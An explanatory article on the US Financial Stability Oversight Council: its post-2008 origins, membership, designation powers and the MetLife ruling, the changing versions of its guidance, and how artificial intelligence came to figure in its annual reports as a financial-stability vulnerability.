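# The Financial Stability Oversight Council: its origins, structure and powers, and how it came to monitor artificial intelligence

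## Why Congress created the council, and how it is built

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a committee of United States financial regulators that watches for risks to the financial system as a whole. The Secretary of the Treasury chairs it. Congress created it in 2010 in the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewrote American financial regulation after the 2008 financial crisis. The council named artificial intelligence (AI) as a vulnerability in the financial system in 2023, and since 2025 it has promoted the technology as well as monitored it. How much this matters in practice depends on the council's design, which lets it look into almost anything but compel very little.

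### The gap that 2008 exposed

In 2008 each American financial regulator oversaw particular firms or markets. None was responsible for monitoring systemic risk, the danger that trouble at one firm or in one market spreads and damages the financial system and the economy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), regulators and others blamed these gaps and the separation between regulators for the slow response to the crisis.

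American International Group (AIG), then one of the world's largest insurers, is the standard example. State insurance commissioners supervised its insurance subsidiaries. But a separate unit, AIG Financial Products, sold credit default swaps, contracts in which AIG collected a regular fee and promised to cover the buyer's losses if a bond defaulted. Many of those bonds were backed by home mortgages, and many of the buyers were large banks. Swaps were not legally insurance, so the state commissioners could not regulate them, and in 2000 Congress had exempted most such contracts from oversight by the securities and futures regulators too. The parent company had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, only because AIG owned a savings bank, and the office's expertise was in savings banks.

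The swaps required AIG to post cash collateral if the bonds lost value or its own credit rating fell, and both happened. AIG's life insurers were losing cash at the same time because they had lent out securities and invested the proceeds in mortgage bonds. Rating agencies downgraded the company on 15 September 2008, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, and AIG could not raise the cash it needed. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion, and the government took a stake of almost 80 percent. The government's total commitment later reached about $182 billion. Officials were worried less about AIG's shareholders than about the banks that had bought its protection, which would all have faced losses at once. No supervisor had been tracking how much AIG owed in total or to whom.

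Timothy Geithner's Treasury published its reform plan in June 2009. Both chambers of Congress used it as a template and then revised it heavily, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act*. The Treasury wanted an eight-member council to advise the Federal Reserve, which would decide which large firms needed its supervision. Many members of Congress thought the Federal Reserve had missed the crisis and did not want it to make that decision. Under the law President Obama signed on 21 July 2010, the council votes on which nonbank companies need federal supervision, and the Federal Reserve then supervises them. Congress also added two voting seats to the proposed eight and created a research office.

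Ronald Reagan had set up a similar body, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, by executive order in 1988, after the stock market crash of the previous October. It brought together the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the two market regulators, and had no powers of its own. The Treasury plan would have replaced the group, but Congress left it in place. In 2021 officials used it, rather than the council, to work out proposals on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. The Congressional Research Service notes several such cases since 2020 in which a few regulators worked together outside the council, and asks whether fifteen members are too many to set policy.

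### Three purposes and a missing definition

Congress set out the council's purposes in the *Council authority* section of the U.S. Code, the official compilation of federal statutes. The council's first job is to identify what could destabilize the American financial system. It must also strengthen market discipline and respond when new threats appear. "Market discipline" here means that shareholders, creditors and trading partners of large firms should stop expecting the government to cover their losses, as it had just done for many of AIG's.

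The council's duty to identify risks covers the distress or ongoing activities of large banks and nonbank financial companies, and also risks "that could arise outside the financial services marketplace". A war or a cyberattack would qualify, as would a failure at a technology supplier if enough banks depended on it.

Congress never defined "financial stability", so Treasury secretaries have a good deal of freedom over what the council studies, though their choice of definition doesn't change its legal powers. Secretary Steven Mnuchin reportedly told Congress in 2019 that climate change was outside the council's purview. Janet Yellen made it a major theme and set up two committees on it, which the council disbanded under Scott Bessent in September 2025. In the letter that opens FSOC's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), Bessent pointed out that Congress had not defined the term and argued that stability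 also requires economic growth and economic security.

### Who sits on the council

The council has ten voting and five nonvoting members, listed in the U.S. Code section *Financial Stability Oversight Council established*. Most of the voting members head a member agency, a regulator that keeps its own legal powers. The names below come mainly from the attendance list for the 29 September 2026 meeting, published in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

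| Seat | What the agency or official oversees | Holder |
|---|---|---|
| **Voting** | | |
| Treasury Secretary (chair) | Economic and fiscal policy | Scott Bessent |
| Federal Reserve Board | Bank holding companies, some state banks | Kevin Warsh |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks, federal savings associations | Jonathan Gould |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Consumer loans, cards and other retail finance | Mark Paoletta (acting) |
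| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Securities markets, investment funds | Paul Atkins |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation | Deposit insurance, other state banks | Travis Hill |
| Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) | Futures and most swaps | Michael Selig |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Federal Home Loan Banks | William Pulte |
| National Credit Union Administration | Credit unions | John Crews |
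| Independent insurance member | No agency; brings insurance expertise | Apparently vacant |
| **Nonvoting** | | |
| Office of Financial Research | Data and research for the council | Lincoln Foran performing the duties, March 2026 |
| Federal Insurance Office | Monitors insurers, does not regulate them | Steven Seitz |
| State insurance commissioner | Insurers in the state | Elizabeth Dwyer, Rhode Island |
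| State banking supervisor | State-chartered banks | Lise Kruse, North Dakota |
| State securities commissioner | Local securities firms and offerings | Melanie Lubin, Maryland |

The council has an insurance seat because of AIG. States regulate insurance, so none of the federal agencies on the council would have known the business, and policymakers added a voting expert late in the drafting, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *A Simple Fix to Maintain FSOC's Insurance Expertise*. The seat now appears to be vacant. In December 2017, President Trump chose Thomas Workman, a former head of a life insurers' trade group, for a six-year term (Insurance Journal, 2017). A member may stay for at most eighteen months after a term ends, which would have taken Workman to the second half of 2025. Nine voting members signed the December 2025 annual report, none of them for insurance, and the attendance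 lists for March, July and September 2026 show no insurance member either. With nine voters instead of ten, a simple majority falls from six votes to five, and if the council considered an insurer, no voting member would be there for their knowledge of insurance.

Only the head of an agency can cast its vote, and may do so at their own discretion even if a bipartisan commission runs the agency. Fellow commissioners have no right to attend meetings, and some at the SEC complained about this in 2014. The chair calls the meetings and in practice sets the agenda, and many decisions cannot pass without the chair's vote. According to the Congressional Research Service, someone has to bring the regulators together, but this arrangement also gives the Treasury, which is part of the President's administration, a way to press its agenda on agencies that Congress meant to be independent. It is unclear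 how much pressure there has been. Members have rarely disagreed in public, which could be due to good coordination, Treasury influence, or presidents appointing like-minded people.

### The Office of Financial Research and the money

The Office of Financial Research (OFR) collects data and does research for the council. It is part of the Treasury, but Congress tried to make it partly independent of the secretary. The President appoints its director for six years with the Senate's consent, and the director consults the secretary on budget and research but doesn't have to follow the secretary's advice. In practice the office has had little independence. No director has served a full term, the President can dismiss a director without giving a reason, and the office has had no permanent director since 2022. FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2026) for the 25 March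 meeting list Lincoln Foran as "performing the duties of the Director".

The office's one hard power is to require reports, on the council's behalf, from any bank holding company or nonbank financial company. The council uses these reports to judge whether the company, or a market in which it takes part, threatens financial stability. Before requiring a report, the office must coordinate with the company's regulator and use existing data wherever possible. It can back its demands with subpoenas. If the council still cannot decide whether a US nonbank financial company poses a threat, it can ask the Federal Reserve to examine the company. These powers cover only financial companies, so the council cannot use them on a software or cloud company whose main business is not finance, even if many banks rely on it.

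Some of the data the office collects is not available anywhere else. In the repo market, firms borrow cash for short periods against securities, and the office collects data on the loans that two parties arrange directly, without a clearing house. If the office closed, another agency would have to take over the collection, assuming one had the authority.

A levy on bank holding companies with more than $250 billion in assets funds both the council and the OFR, so neither depends on annual appropriations from Congress. Any nonbank the council designated would also pay the levy. In fiscal 2024 the OFR had 162 full-time staff and a budget of $119 million, while the council had 36 staff and $11 million. Both have tended to grow under Democratic Treasury secretaries and shrink under Republican ones, the OFR more sharply. The Treasury's budget request for fiscal 2026 goes well beyond that pattern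 and would cut the OFR from 196 staff to 72 and its spending by 22.7 percent. That would leave the office smaller than at any time since its start-up years, though actual numbers have often differed from such plans. In May 2025 the House passed a provision that could have ended the OFR's funding, but the final law left it out.

The council's own budget is small for its remit. On 29 September 2026, members approved $9,337,069 for fiscal 2027 to cover the council's office at the Treasury and the office of the independent insurance member. Most of the council's expertise has to come from the staff of its member agencies.

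### What the council can do

The council's mildest tool is discussion, and its members must meet at least once a quarter. In March 2026, for example, they heard a presentation on market conditions that partly covered private credit, meaning loans to companies from investment funds instead of banks. Luke Pettit, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, explained why the banks that lend to these funds looked safe. The funds had lent companies about 45 percent of the value behind the loans, and the banks had lent the funds about half of that amount. A bank's exposure was therefore only about 22.5 percent of the underlying value, which would have to fall by more than three quarters before the bank lost anything. Pettit also acknowledged that the exact amount of bank lending to private credit was unknown. Members asked questions, and Bessent said the Treasury would continue monitoring with the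 other agencies. Such a discussion can raise a concern with nine regulators at once, which nobody could do about AIG in 2007, but it does not oblige any of them to act.

The annual report to Congress is more formal. It must cover:

- the council's activities
- significant market and regulatory developments, with an assessment of their effect on stability
- potential emerging threats
- every designation and the basis for it
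- any recommendations the council has made in disputes between agencies over jurisdiction, and what came of them
- recommendations to strengthen US financial markets, promote market discipline and maintain investor confidence

The chair must then testify before a committee of each chamber, though Congress has not always held the hearings. Each voting member must also sign a statement that either affirms that everyone is taking all reasonable steps to ensure stability or sets out what more they should do. In December 2025 all nine signatories said that more was needed but mostly asked for action on the report's own recommendations, so the statements seem to provide little accountability.

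The Congressional Research Service criticizes the council's annual reports for covering the same topics year after year and for recommendations that mostly urge agencies to keep monitoring or continue existing policy. The 2022 report warned about the danger that rising interest rates posed to banks, but the warning was in a text box on page 38 of a report hundreds of pages long, where it was unlikely to prompt anyone to act. Regulators took no public action, and three of the four largest bank failures in American history followed in the spring of 2023, in large part because of interest rates.

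Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act gives some of the council's recommendations more weight. If the council finds that a financial activity could spread serious liquidity or credit problems through the system, it can recommend that the responsible regulator apply stricter standards or prohibit the activity. It must first consult the regulator, invite public comment and consider the cost to long-term growth. According to the text on FindLaw, the regulator must then either impose the standards, or similar ones that the council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it will not. The council reports the outcome to Congress. If no regulator has authority over the company, the council can only recommend legislation.

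The council has started this procedure once, over money market funds. These funds hold short-term debt, and savers treat them much like bank accounts because a share normally stays worth one dollar. In September 2008 the Reserve Primary Fund lost money on Lehman debt, its shares fell below a dollar, and investors fled similar funds until the government offered a guarantee. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, wanted tougher rules but could not get a majority of the commission to support them, and reportedly turned to the council for help. In November 2012 the council published draft recommendations for comment, including one to let the funds' share prices float. The SEC adopted its own reforms in 2014. The council never issued a final recommendation, so the 90-day period never began. Pressure from the council probably helped, but the commission also had a new chair by then. A single case that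 ended before a final recommendation is weak evidence of how section 120 would work against an agency determined to resist.

Designation is stronger because it changes a company's legal position even if the company objects. One form covers financial market utilities, the firms that process payments and settle trades. A clearing house, for example, stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and meets the obligation if either defaults, so its failure would harm everyone who trades through it. The U.S. Code's *Designation of systemic importance* section lets the council designate such a firm by a two-thirds vote that includes the chair. The council designated eight in July 2012, as American Banker reported in *Financial Utilities Are First to Get Systemic Label*. The list has not changed since and includes the Chicago Mercantile Exchange and the Depository Trust Company, the central depository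 for American securities.

These designations caused little controversy because each utility kept its existing regulator and, in return for tougher risk-management standards, gained access to accounts and emergency loans at the Federal Reserve. The utility's regulator, whether the Federal Reserve, the SEC or the CFTC, wrote those standards after consulting the council.

The council also has two strong powers that it has never used. By a two-thirds vote, it can set aside a CFPB rule or allow the Federal Reserve to restrict the business of a very large bank that poses a grave threat to financial stability. After AIG, Congress mainly wanted the council to be able to designate nonbank financial companies, such as insurers and lenders, for Federal Reserve supervision. The council met far more resistance to these designations than it had from financial market utilities.

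## Designating nonbank companies, from AIG to MetLife and after

Section 113 of the Dodd-Frank Act lets the council designate a nonbank financial company on either of two grounds. The first is that "material financial distress" at the company could threaten US financial stability, as it did at AIG. The second is that the nature, size, concentration or interconnectedness of the company's activities could pose the same threat, even if the company is healthy. The council has designated four companies, all on the first ground. It later rescinded three of the designations, and a court overturned the fourth.

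### From first review to Federal Reserve supervision

Staff begin with a preliminary review based on public and regulatory data. FSOC's *Guidance on Nonbank Financial Company Determinations* (2023) gives the company at least 60 days' notice before the council votes on whether to begin a second-stage review. In that stage the council collects confidential information from the company, usually through the OFR. It must consider ten factors listed by Congress, including the company's leverage (how much it relies on borrowed money), its ties to other large financial firms and the regulation it already faces. If the council then proposes a designation, it must explain why in writing, and the company has 30 days to ask for a hearing. In an emergency the council can designate the company first and hold the hearing afterwards.

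A designation needs the votes of two-thirds of the voting members then serving, including the chair's. That means seven votes on a full council of ten, or six with nine members, as there appear to be now. Because the threshold depends on the number of members serving, not the number present, an abstention has the same effect as a vote against. Four members can block a designation on a council of either size, and the Treasury Secretary, as chair, can block one alone.

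The company can sue within 30 days of the final decision. A federal judge may overturn the designation only if it was "arbitrary and capricious", which in practice means the council ignored something important or reasoned badly. The council must re-examine each designation at least once a year, and it can end one by the same two-thirds vote.

The Federal Reserve supervises a designated company alongside its existing regulators. It examines the company and its subsidiaries, sets prudential standards on capital, liquidity and risk management, and runs stress tests. It also requires a "living will", a plan for winding the company up in bankruptcy without a rescue. The council votes on a designation without knowing exactly what the standards will require, because the Federal Reserve tailors them to the company afterward. The Federal Reserve proposed standards for designated insurers in 2016 but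 hadn't finished them when the last insurer left its supervision.

### The four companies

The council's 2012 guidance used numerical thresholds to pick out companies for review. A company needed at least $50 billion in assets and had to meet at least one of these tests:

- $20 billion in debt
- $3.5 billion in derivative liabilities
- $30 billion in credit default swaps that other parties had traded on the company's own debt
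- assets of at least 15 times equity
- debt due within a year equal to at least 10 percent of assets

MetLife, the largest American life insurer, ended 2013 with about $885 billion in assets and $26 billion in debt, enough to meet the tests for size and debt. It fell well short on leverage, but meeting one test was enough to open a review. The last two tests exclude separate accounts, which hold customers' investments apart from the insurer's own. Without those accounts, MetLife had about $568 billion in assets and $62 billion in equity, a ratio of roughly 9 to 1.

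| Company | Designated | Ended | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | The council released it after it had shrunk and cut its derivatives business |
| GE Capital, General Electric's lending arm | July 2013 | June 2016 | The council released it after it had shed more than half its assets |
| Prudential Financial, an insurer | September 2013 | October 2018 | The council released it after reassessing the risk |
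| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | A federal judge overturned the designation |

GE Capital is the best evidence that designation can change a company. In 2015, General Electric announced that it would sell most of the business and said publicly that it wanted to escape the designation. GE Capital also came to rely much less on short-term borrowing, which had nearly caused it to fail in 2008. But General Electric had other reasons to sell, as investors had come to dislike owning a large lender inside an industrial company.

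Prudential's release is harder to explain by changes at the company, which had more assets in 2018 than when the council designated it. The council cited stronger state supervision and new analysis of what the company's failure would do, but the council's membership had also changed with the administration. Roy Woodall, the independent insurance member when Prudential was designated, had opposed the designation because he found the council's scenario of policyholders rushing to withdraw their money unrealistic. He also voted against designating MetLife.

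### The MetLife ruling

MetLife sued in January 2015. Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington ruled in its favor on 30 March 2016, for three main reasons.

In designating MetLife, the council departed from its own 2012 guidance, which sorted the analysis into six categories. Size, interconnectedness and substitutability (how easily other firms could replace the company's services) were about the damage a failure would do. Leverage, liquidity and existing regulation were about how vulnerable the company was to failing. The council instead assumed that MetLife was already in distress and used all six categories to judge the damage. An agency can change its policy if it acknowledges the change and gives reasons, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing.

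The council's guidance defined a threat as an impairment of the financial system severe enough to do significant damage to the broader economy. Collyer also found that the council had not shown how trouble at MetLife would cause such damage. The council had added up what other firms had at stake in MetLife without properly allowing for collateral and other protections. It never estimated how much those firms would lose or whether the losses would destabilize them.

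Collyer's last objection was that the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. She relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court held that an agency regulating where "appropriate" had to consider cost. Section 113's list of considerations ends with any other risk-related factors the council deems appropriate, and she reasoned that heavy compliance costs could make a company more fragile. This seems the weakest part of the ruling, because the Supreme Court was reading a different statute and "appropriate" in section 113 describes the council's choice of extra risk factors.

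The council appealed. It argued that the likelihood of distress was irrelevant because section 113 concerns what would happen if a company fell into distress, and that Congress had not listed cost among the factors the council had to consider. Jack Lew, who chaired the council as Treasury Secretary, said the court had imposed requirements Congress never enacted.

The appeals court heard arguments in October 2016 but had not ruled by April 2017, when President Trump ordered the Treasury to review the designation process. In January 2018 the council, now chaired by Steven Mnuchin, agreed with MetLife to drop the appeal. Collyer's ruling stands, but it does not bind other judges, and no appeals court has decided whether the council must consider the cost of designation or the likelihood of a company's distress.

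### Four versions of the guidance

The council has since rewritten its guidance along partisan lines. The 2019 version, under Mnuchin, adopted the cost and likelihood analyses that MetLife had wanted. It also added an activities-based approach, under which the council would first try to have existing regulators deal with a risky product or practice across the market, and would consider designating a single company only if that failed. The council removed all of this in 2023 under Janet Yellen, and in March 2026, under Scott Bessent, it proposed bringing most of it back.

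| | 2012 | 2019 | 2023 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activities first? | No | Yes | No; designation on an equal footing with other tools | Yes |
| Cost-benefit analysis? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Likelihood of distress? | Guidance covered vulnerability, but the council assumed distress | Yes | No | Yes, but distress need not be likely |
| What is a "threat"? | Impairment that would do "significant damage" to the economy | Impairment that would do "severe damage" | Events that could "substantially impair" the system's ability to support the economy | Same as 2019 |

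In 2023 FSOC argued that the 2019 tests had made designation unworkable. It said the council would have had to wait for other regulators to act, however urgent the risk. It also said that crises are too unpredictable for a useful estimate of costs and benefits, and that an official assessment that a company might fail could start a run on it.

FSOC's 2026 proposal, *Authority to Require Supervision and Regulation of Certain Nonbank Financial Companies*, partly answers these objections. The council would study what could push a company into distress, assuming a weak economy and stress across the industry, but would not have to find that distress was reasonably likely. It would quantify costs and benefits where it could and explain where it couldn't. For a company that operates like a bank, it could estimate the cost from the rules for bank holding companies with at least $250 billion in assets.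 Insurers and asset managers have no such ready comparison.

The proposal would also give companies and their regulators more chances to fix a problem before the council designates a company. The council could write to a regulator about a risk and ask for a detailed plan by a set date. If it was already reviewing a company, it would identify steps that the company or its regulators could take, and would generally expect them to address the risk within 180 days. These procedures could make informal pressure more effective, but the regulator would still decide what to do.

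Three changes affect which vulnerabilities the council would look for. It would add asset valuations to the list, because a sharp fall in prices can cause large losses for everyone exposed to the assets, especially if their holdings are concentrated. It would also add impediments to economic growth and economic security, in line with Bessent's wider priorities. A regulation that held back growth could therefore count as a risk to financial stability, and the council would weigh a designation's effect on growth as one of its costs. The council would drop "destabilizing activities", a category from 2023 that it now considers vague and circular.

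All the voting members present backed publication on 25 March 2026, and comments closed on 14 May, according to the law firm Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026). At its July meeting, the council heard a summary of the comments and was still working on a final version, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026). Newsroom America's account of the 29 September meeting mentions no vote on a final version, so the 2023 guidance appears to remain in force.

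None of these documents binds the council as a statute does. The council could depart from its guidance if it acknowledged doing so and explained why. But Collyer's ruling shows that a court can hold the council to its guidance, and since 2019 the council's own rules have required it to seek public comment before replacing that guidance. The 2023 revision took more than six months from proposal to adoption. A future council that wanted to act against a company quickly would have to justify an exception or use its emergency power.

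### How hard should designation be?

Supporters of a high bar think that risks usually come from a practice rather than a company. If the council designates only one insurer, its competitors can sell the same product more cheaply, and the risk may move to them. Supporters also think existing regulators know their industries better than the council does. SEC chairman Paul Atkins, in *Remarks At The US Financial Stability Oversight Council Meeting* (2026), called the proposal a step in the right direction and noted his long-standing skepticism of nonbank designation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Applauds House Passage of FSOC Improvement Act* describes designation as a "tool of last resort". The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund managers, welcomed the proposal in *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026). Both groups represent companies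 that might bear the costs of designation.

Former Treasury secretaries Timothy Geithner, Jack Lew and Janet Yellen and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke warned that the first Trump administration's changes would make it "impossible to prevent the build-up of risk" in dangerous institutions. Representative Joyce Beatty read from their letter in the House in February 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written jointly with Americans for Financial Reform Education Fund and the Sierra Club, opposes the 2026 proposal for similar reasons. "Impossible" is too strong, since the council could still designate a company after completing the extra steps. But the council's emergency power is a poor substitute for early action, because an emergency usually becomes visible only after the risk has built up. FSOC acknowledges in the proposal that the main economic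 cost of the changes is delay.

The AIG case can support either view. Proper regulation of its swaps would have dealt with much of the danger without anyone designating the whole group, but Congress would first have had to give a regulator that authority. The argument for designation is strongest when a risk falls between regulators, which even the 2019 guidance named as a case in which the council might designate a company. Where a capable regulator already exists, most of the disagreement is about how long the council should wait for it to act.

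So far, the council's willingness to designate companies may have mattered more than the wording of its guidance. It has designated no nonbank financial company since MetLife in 2014, although Yellen's council worked under the looser guidance for its last year. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), published in July by a committee of federal inspectors general, covers December 2019 to July 2024. The council's committee on designations did not meet in that time, even though its charter called for quarterly meetings. Officials said that they had not selected any company for it to consider, and that two other committees were watching for risks.

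The auditors suggested changing the charter so that the committee would have to meet only when a company was under in-depth review. They declined to judge whether the 2023 guidance was adequate because the council was about to replace it. Member agencies told the auditors that the process worked, but those agencies had helped to write it, and the council had not used it to designate a company.

Congress may settle part of the dispute by statute, which a future council could not undo by rewriting its guidance. H.R. 3682, from Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga, would require the council to consult a company and its main regulator before voting on a proposed designation. The council would also have to conclude that other action by itself or the regulator, or a written plan from the company, was impracticable or insufficient. It could waive this in an emergency. The bill does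 not require a cost-benefit analysis or a finding about likelihood, which may help explain its support among Democrats who opposed the 2019 guidance.

Section 113 already requires the council to consult a company's main regulator, and the existing guidance provides for meetings with the company. Huizenga was therefore wrong about current practice when he said in the House debate that the council had previously consulted neither companies nor their regulators. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill by 47 votes to 4 in September 2025, as ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported, and the full House passed it by voice vote on 9 February 2026. It went to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, according to LegiScan's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Improvement Act of 2025* (2025). A companion bill from Republican Mike Rounds and Democrat Gary Peters is before the same committee.

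### Could the council designate an AI company?

The council can consider whether a company poses a threat only if the company meets the definition of a nonbank financial company in section 102 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It must be "predominantly engaged in financial activities", which means those activities make up at least 85 percent of either its consolidated annual gross revenue or its consolidated assets. In April 2013 the Federal Reserve completed the detailed rule on how to apply this test. Insurance Journal reported at the time that business groups had threatened to sue the council if it designated companies before the rule was ready. MetLife later argued that its foreign insurance business did not count towards the 85 percent, but Collyer rejected that argument.

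Some technology work does count as financial. The definition takes its list of financial activities from banking law, and the list includes processing and storing financial data for others. Some of a cloud company's work for banks might therefore qualify, but the rest of its business would far outweigh it. Amazon, whose cloud division serves many banks, had revenue of about $638 billion in 2024, of which the cloud division brought in $108 billion. Even if the whole division had counted as financial, it would have accounted for only 17 percent of Amazon's revenue and around a quarter of its assets, far below the 85 percent threshold.

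A general-purpose AI developer has the same problem. If it earned $10 billion from financial activities, it would pass the revenue test only if it earned less than about $1.8 billion from everything else. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to programmers, consumers and businesses of all kinds, so they almost certainly fail the test. Selling a chatbot to a bank may not count as a financial activity if the bank uses it to draft emails.

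A specialized AI company could meet the definition of a nonbank financial company. A vendor whose AI only processed loan applications for banks might earn nearly all its revenue from financial data processing, and a company that used AI to make loans itself would plainly be financial. The council would still have to show a threat to financial stability. The 2026 proposal describes one way such a threat could arise, when a few firms dominate a critical service and customers have no ready substitute. The largest cloud companies fit that description fairly well, but their nonfinancial business keeps them outside the definition.

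Under the 2026 proposal, the council could also designate a subsidiary that met the definition by itself, such as a technology company's lending or payments arm. Section 113 has an anti-evasion provision for companies that arrange their affairs to avoid designation, but it covers only their financial activities. In either case, the Federal Reserve would supervise the financial business but not the parent's general-purpose cloud or AI business.

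## How technology, and then AI, entered the annual reports

The council discussed automation in its first annual report, twelve years before it named AI as a vulnerability, meaning a weakness that could turn a shock into wider financial stress. In between, it covered cyberattacks, online lenders, digital assets and the outside vendors on which financial firms depend. Those reports already described, under other names, many of the dangers that regulators now associate with AI.

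### From the flash crash to shared vendors

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average plunged until it was down about 9 percent on the day, then recovered most of the sudden drop within half an hour. Staff at the SEC and CFTC traced this "flash crash" largely to one automated order. A fund manager had told a program to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed traders passed the contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In its *2011 Annual Report Recommendations* (2011), FSOC asked regulators to make sure their rules "keep pace with changes to trading".

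A year later, the council was more specific. It wrote in FSOC's *2012 Annual Report* (2012) that faster, automated trading required "a parallel acceleration in trading risk management and controls", and it asked the SEC and CFTC to consider error-control standards for exchanges, clearing firms and others. Within weeks Knight Capital, a large stock-trading firm, switched on faulty order-routing software and lost more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. FSOC (2013) cited Knight to show how fast markets could magnify a small failure by "propagating errors quickly and widely". The same report covered sustained cyberattacks on more than a dozen financial institutions, which cut customers off from websites but did not disrupt markets. A year later, the U.S. Treasury (2014) described cybersecurity and other operational risks as a top priority for the council.

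The 2015 report listed financial innovation among the emerging threats, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *FSOC Annual Report Highlights New Emerging Threats* (2015). In 2016 the council discussed distributed ledgers, the shared databases behind cryptocurrencies, and marketplace lending, in which online platforms connect borrowers with investors. It described marketplace lending as "an emerging way to extend credit" that relied on algorithms, American Banker reported. In a passage quoted by JD Supra, the council argued that new products "merit special attention from financial regulators" because they might make existing rules less effective. In 2017 it added that technology could create risks "that are difficult to anticipate", according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Should Eye Risks Tied to Financial Innovation*.

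The council also grew more worried about vendors. In its 2018 report, it noted that "different financial institutions are often serviced by the same providers". A year later, it added that one incident at a critical vendor could therefore disable the backup and recovery plans of several institutions at once.

### What the council wrote about AI in 2023

When AI joined this list depends on how it is defined. The council first treated AI as a vulnerability in its own right in 2023, but noted that year that some statistical techniques in use for decades "could arguably be considered a form of AI". By that definition, the lending algorithms of 2016 might qualify.

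Members approved the report unanimously on 14 December, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Releases 2023 Annual Report* (2023). CBS News (2023) counted 14 risks in the report, including AI, and the law firm Davis Polk (2024) identified AI and insurance as the new entries. Yellen also spoke of AI's potential benefits, saying at the council's meeting that "supporting responsible innovation" could make the financial system more efficient, Fortune (2023) reported.

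The report, which the U.S. Treasury published, has an AI section of less than three pages. The section begins with the benefits of AI: lower costs, greater accuracy, and the ability to find relationships in data that simpler methods miss. Financial firms were already using AI to detect fraud, serve customers, review documents and decide on consumer loans, though some used it far more than others.

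The council then listed risks to "safety and soundness", the regulators' term for a firm's financial health. These included cyber risk and model risk, the danger of relying on a model that is wrong or misused. A model can fit its training data too closely and fail when conditions change. Some models are also "black boxes", so a bank may not be able to tell whether a result is sound or biased against certain borrowers.

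Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, raised further problems. Its errors can be worded so convincingly that only an expert would notice them, and it may answer the same question differently on different days. A bank that buys such a model may not know what data went into it, and the council thought this might make it impossible to control the data properly.

Nearly all of this concerns what could go wrong at a single firm. The AI section does not explain how the damage would spread, although the council had published a general framework for that question a month earlier. Lee (2024), in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council*, described the framework as a detailed explanation of how the council assesses risks. It covers four channels: losses at firms exposed to the one in trouble, forced sales that push down prices, the loss of a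 service others need, and a loss of confidence in similar firms. Those channels suggest how each AI risk could become systemic:

| Risk | At one firm | Across the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Attackers steal data or halt operations | A breach at a shared vendor reaches many firms, and customers lose confidence in the rest |
| Model risk | A model misjudges new conditions | Firms with similar models cut lending or sell assets together |
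| Opaque results | Staff cannot see why the model erred | Errors build up unnoticed, and when they surface investors cannot tell which firms are sound |
| Data | Poor or unsuitable data distort decisions | One flawed dataset feeds decisions at many firms |
| Consumer harm | A lender wrongly refuses borrowers or breaks fair-lending law | Many lenders withdraw credit from the same group, or face large legal losses together |

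Consumer harm seems the least likely of these to threaten the whole system, however serious it is for the people affected. The danger from shared vendors and similar models is greater because it does not depend on any one firm being large.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, made this argument more directly in November 2024. It warned that financial firms depended on a highly concentrated market for specialized hardware, cloud services and pre-trained models, and that common models and data sources could "lead to increased correlations in trading, lending, and pricing". American Banker's *FSOC raises alarm on financial stability risks from AI* credited the council with a similar warning about herd behavior in 2023, but the AI section of that year's report does not contain one.

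### When many lenders share one model

Suppose 40 lenders each hold $2.5 billion of small-business loans, or $100 billion in all, and use the same vendor's model to choose borrowers. The model was trained on data from good years and predicts that 2 percent of the loans will default, but a recession arrives and 6 percent do. If the lenders lose half the value of each defaulted loan, they lose $3 billion instead of the $1 billion they expected.

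Interest payments cover the loss the lenders expected, and the other $2 billion comes out of their capital. If they started with capital equal to 10 percent of their loans, it falls from $10 billion to $8 billion. To get back to 10 percent without raising new capital, they have to shrink their lending to $80 billion. Some businesses that had counted on renewing a loan then default too, and the losses grow. The vendor could make things worse by correcting the model, because all 40 lenders would then tighten their standards at once.

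If only one lender had used the model, it would have lost an extra $50 million and its borrowers could have tried the other 39. Separate models would also help if all 40 lenders made mistakes. If each lender's losses typically differed from its forecast by $50 million in either direction, independently of the others, many of the errors would cancel out. The typical combined error would be $50 million × √40, or about $316 million, compared with $2 billion with a shared model.

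Real lenders use similar data and face the same economy, so their errors are never fully independent, and separate models would protect them less than this. A $2 billion loss also would not endanger American banks, which have more than $2 trillion of combined capital. A shared model's errors would threaten the system only if the model guided decisions across a very large market or at firms with a lot of borrowed money. That happened without AI before 2008, when investors around the world relied on the ratings of three agencies whose models badly underestimated how many American mortgages could default together.

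### The conference, the consultation and the 2024 report

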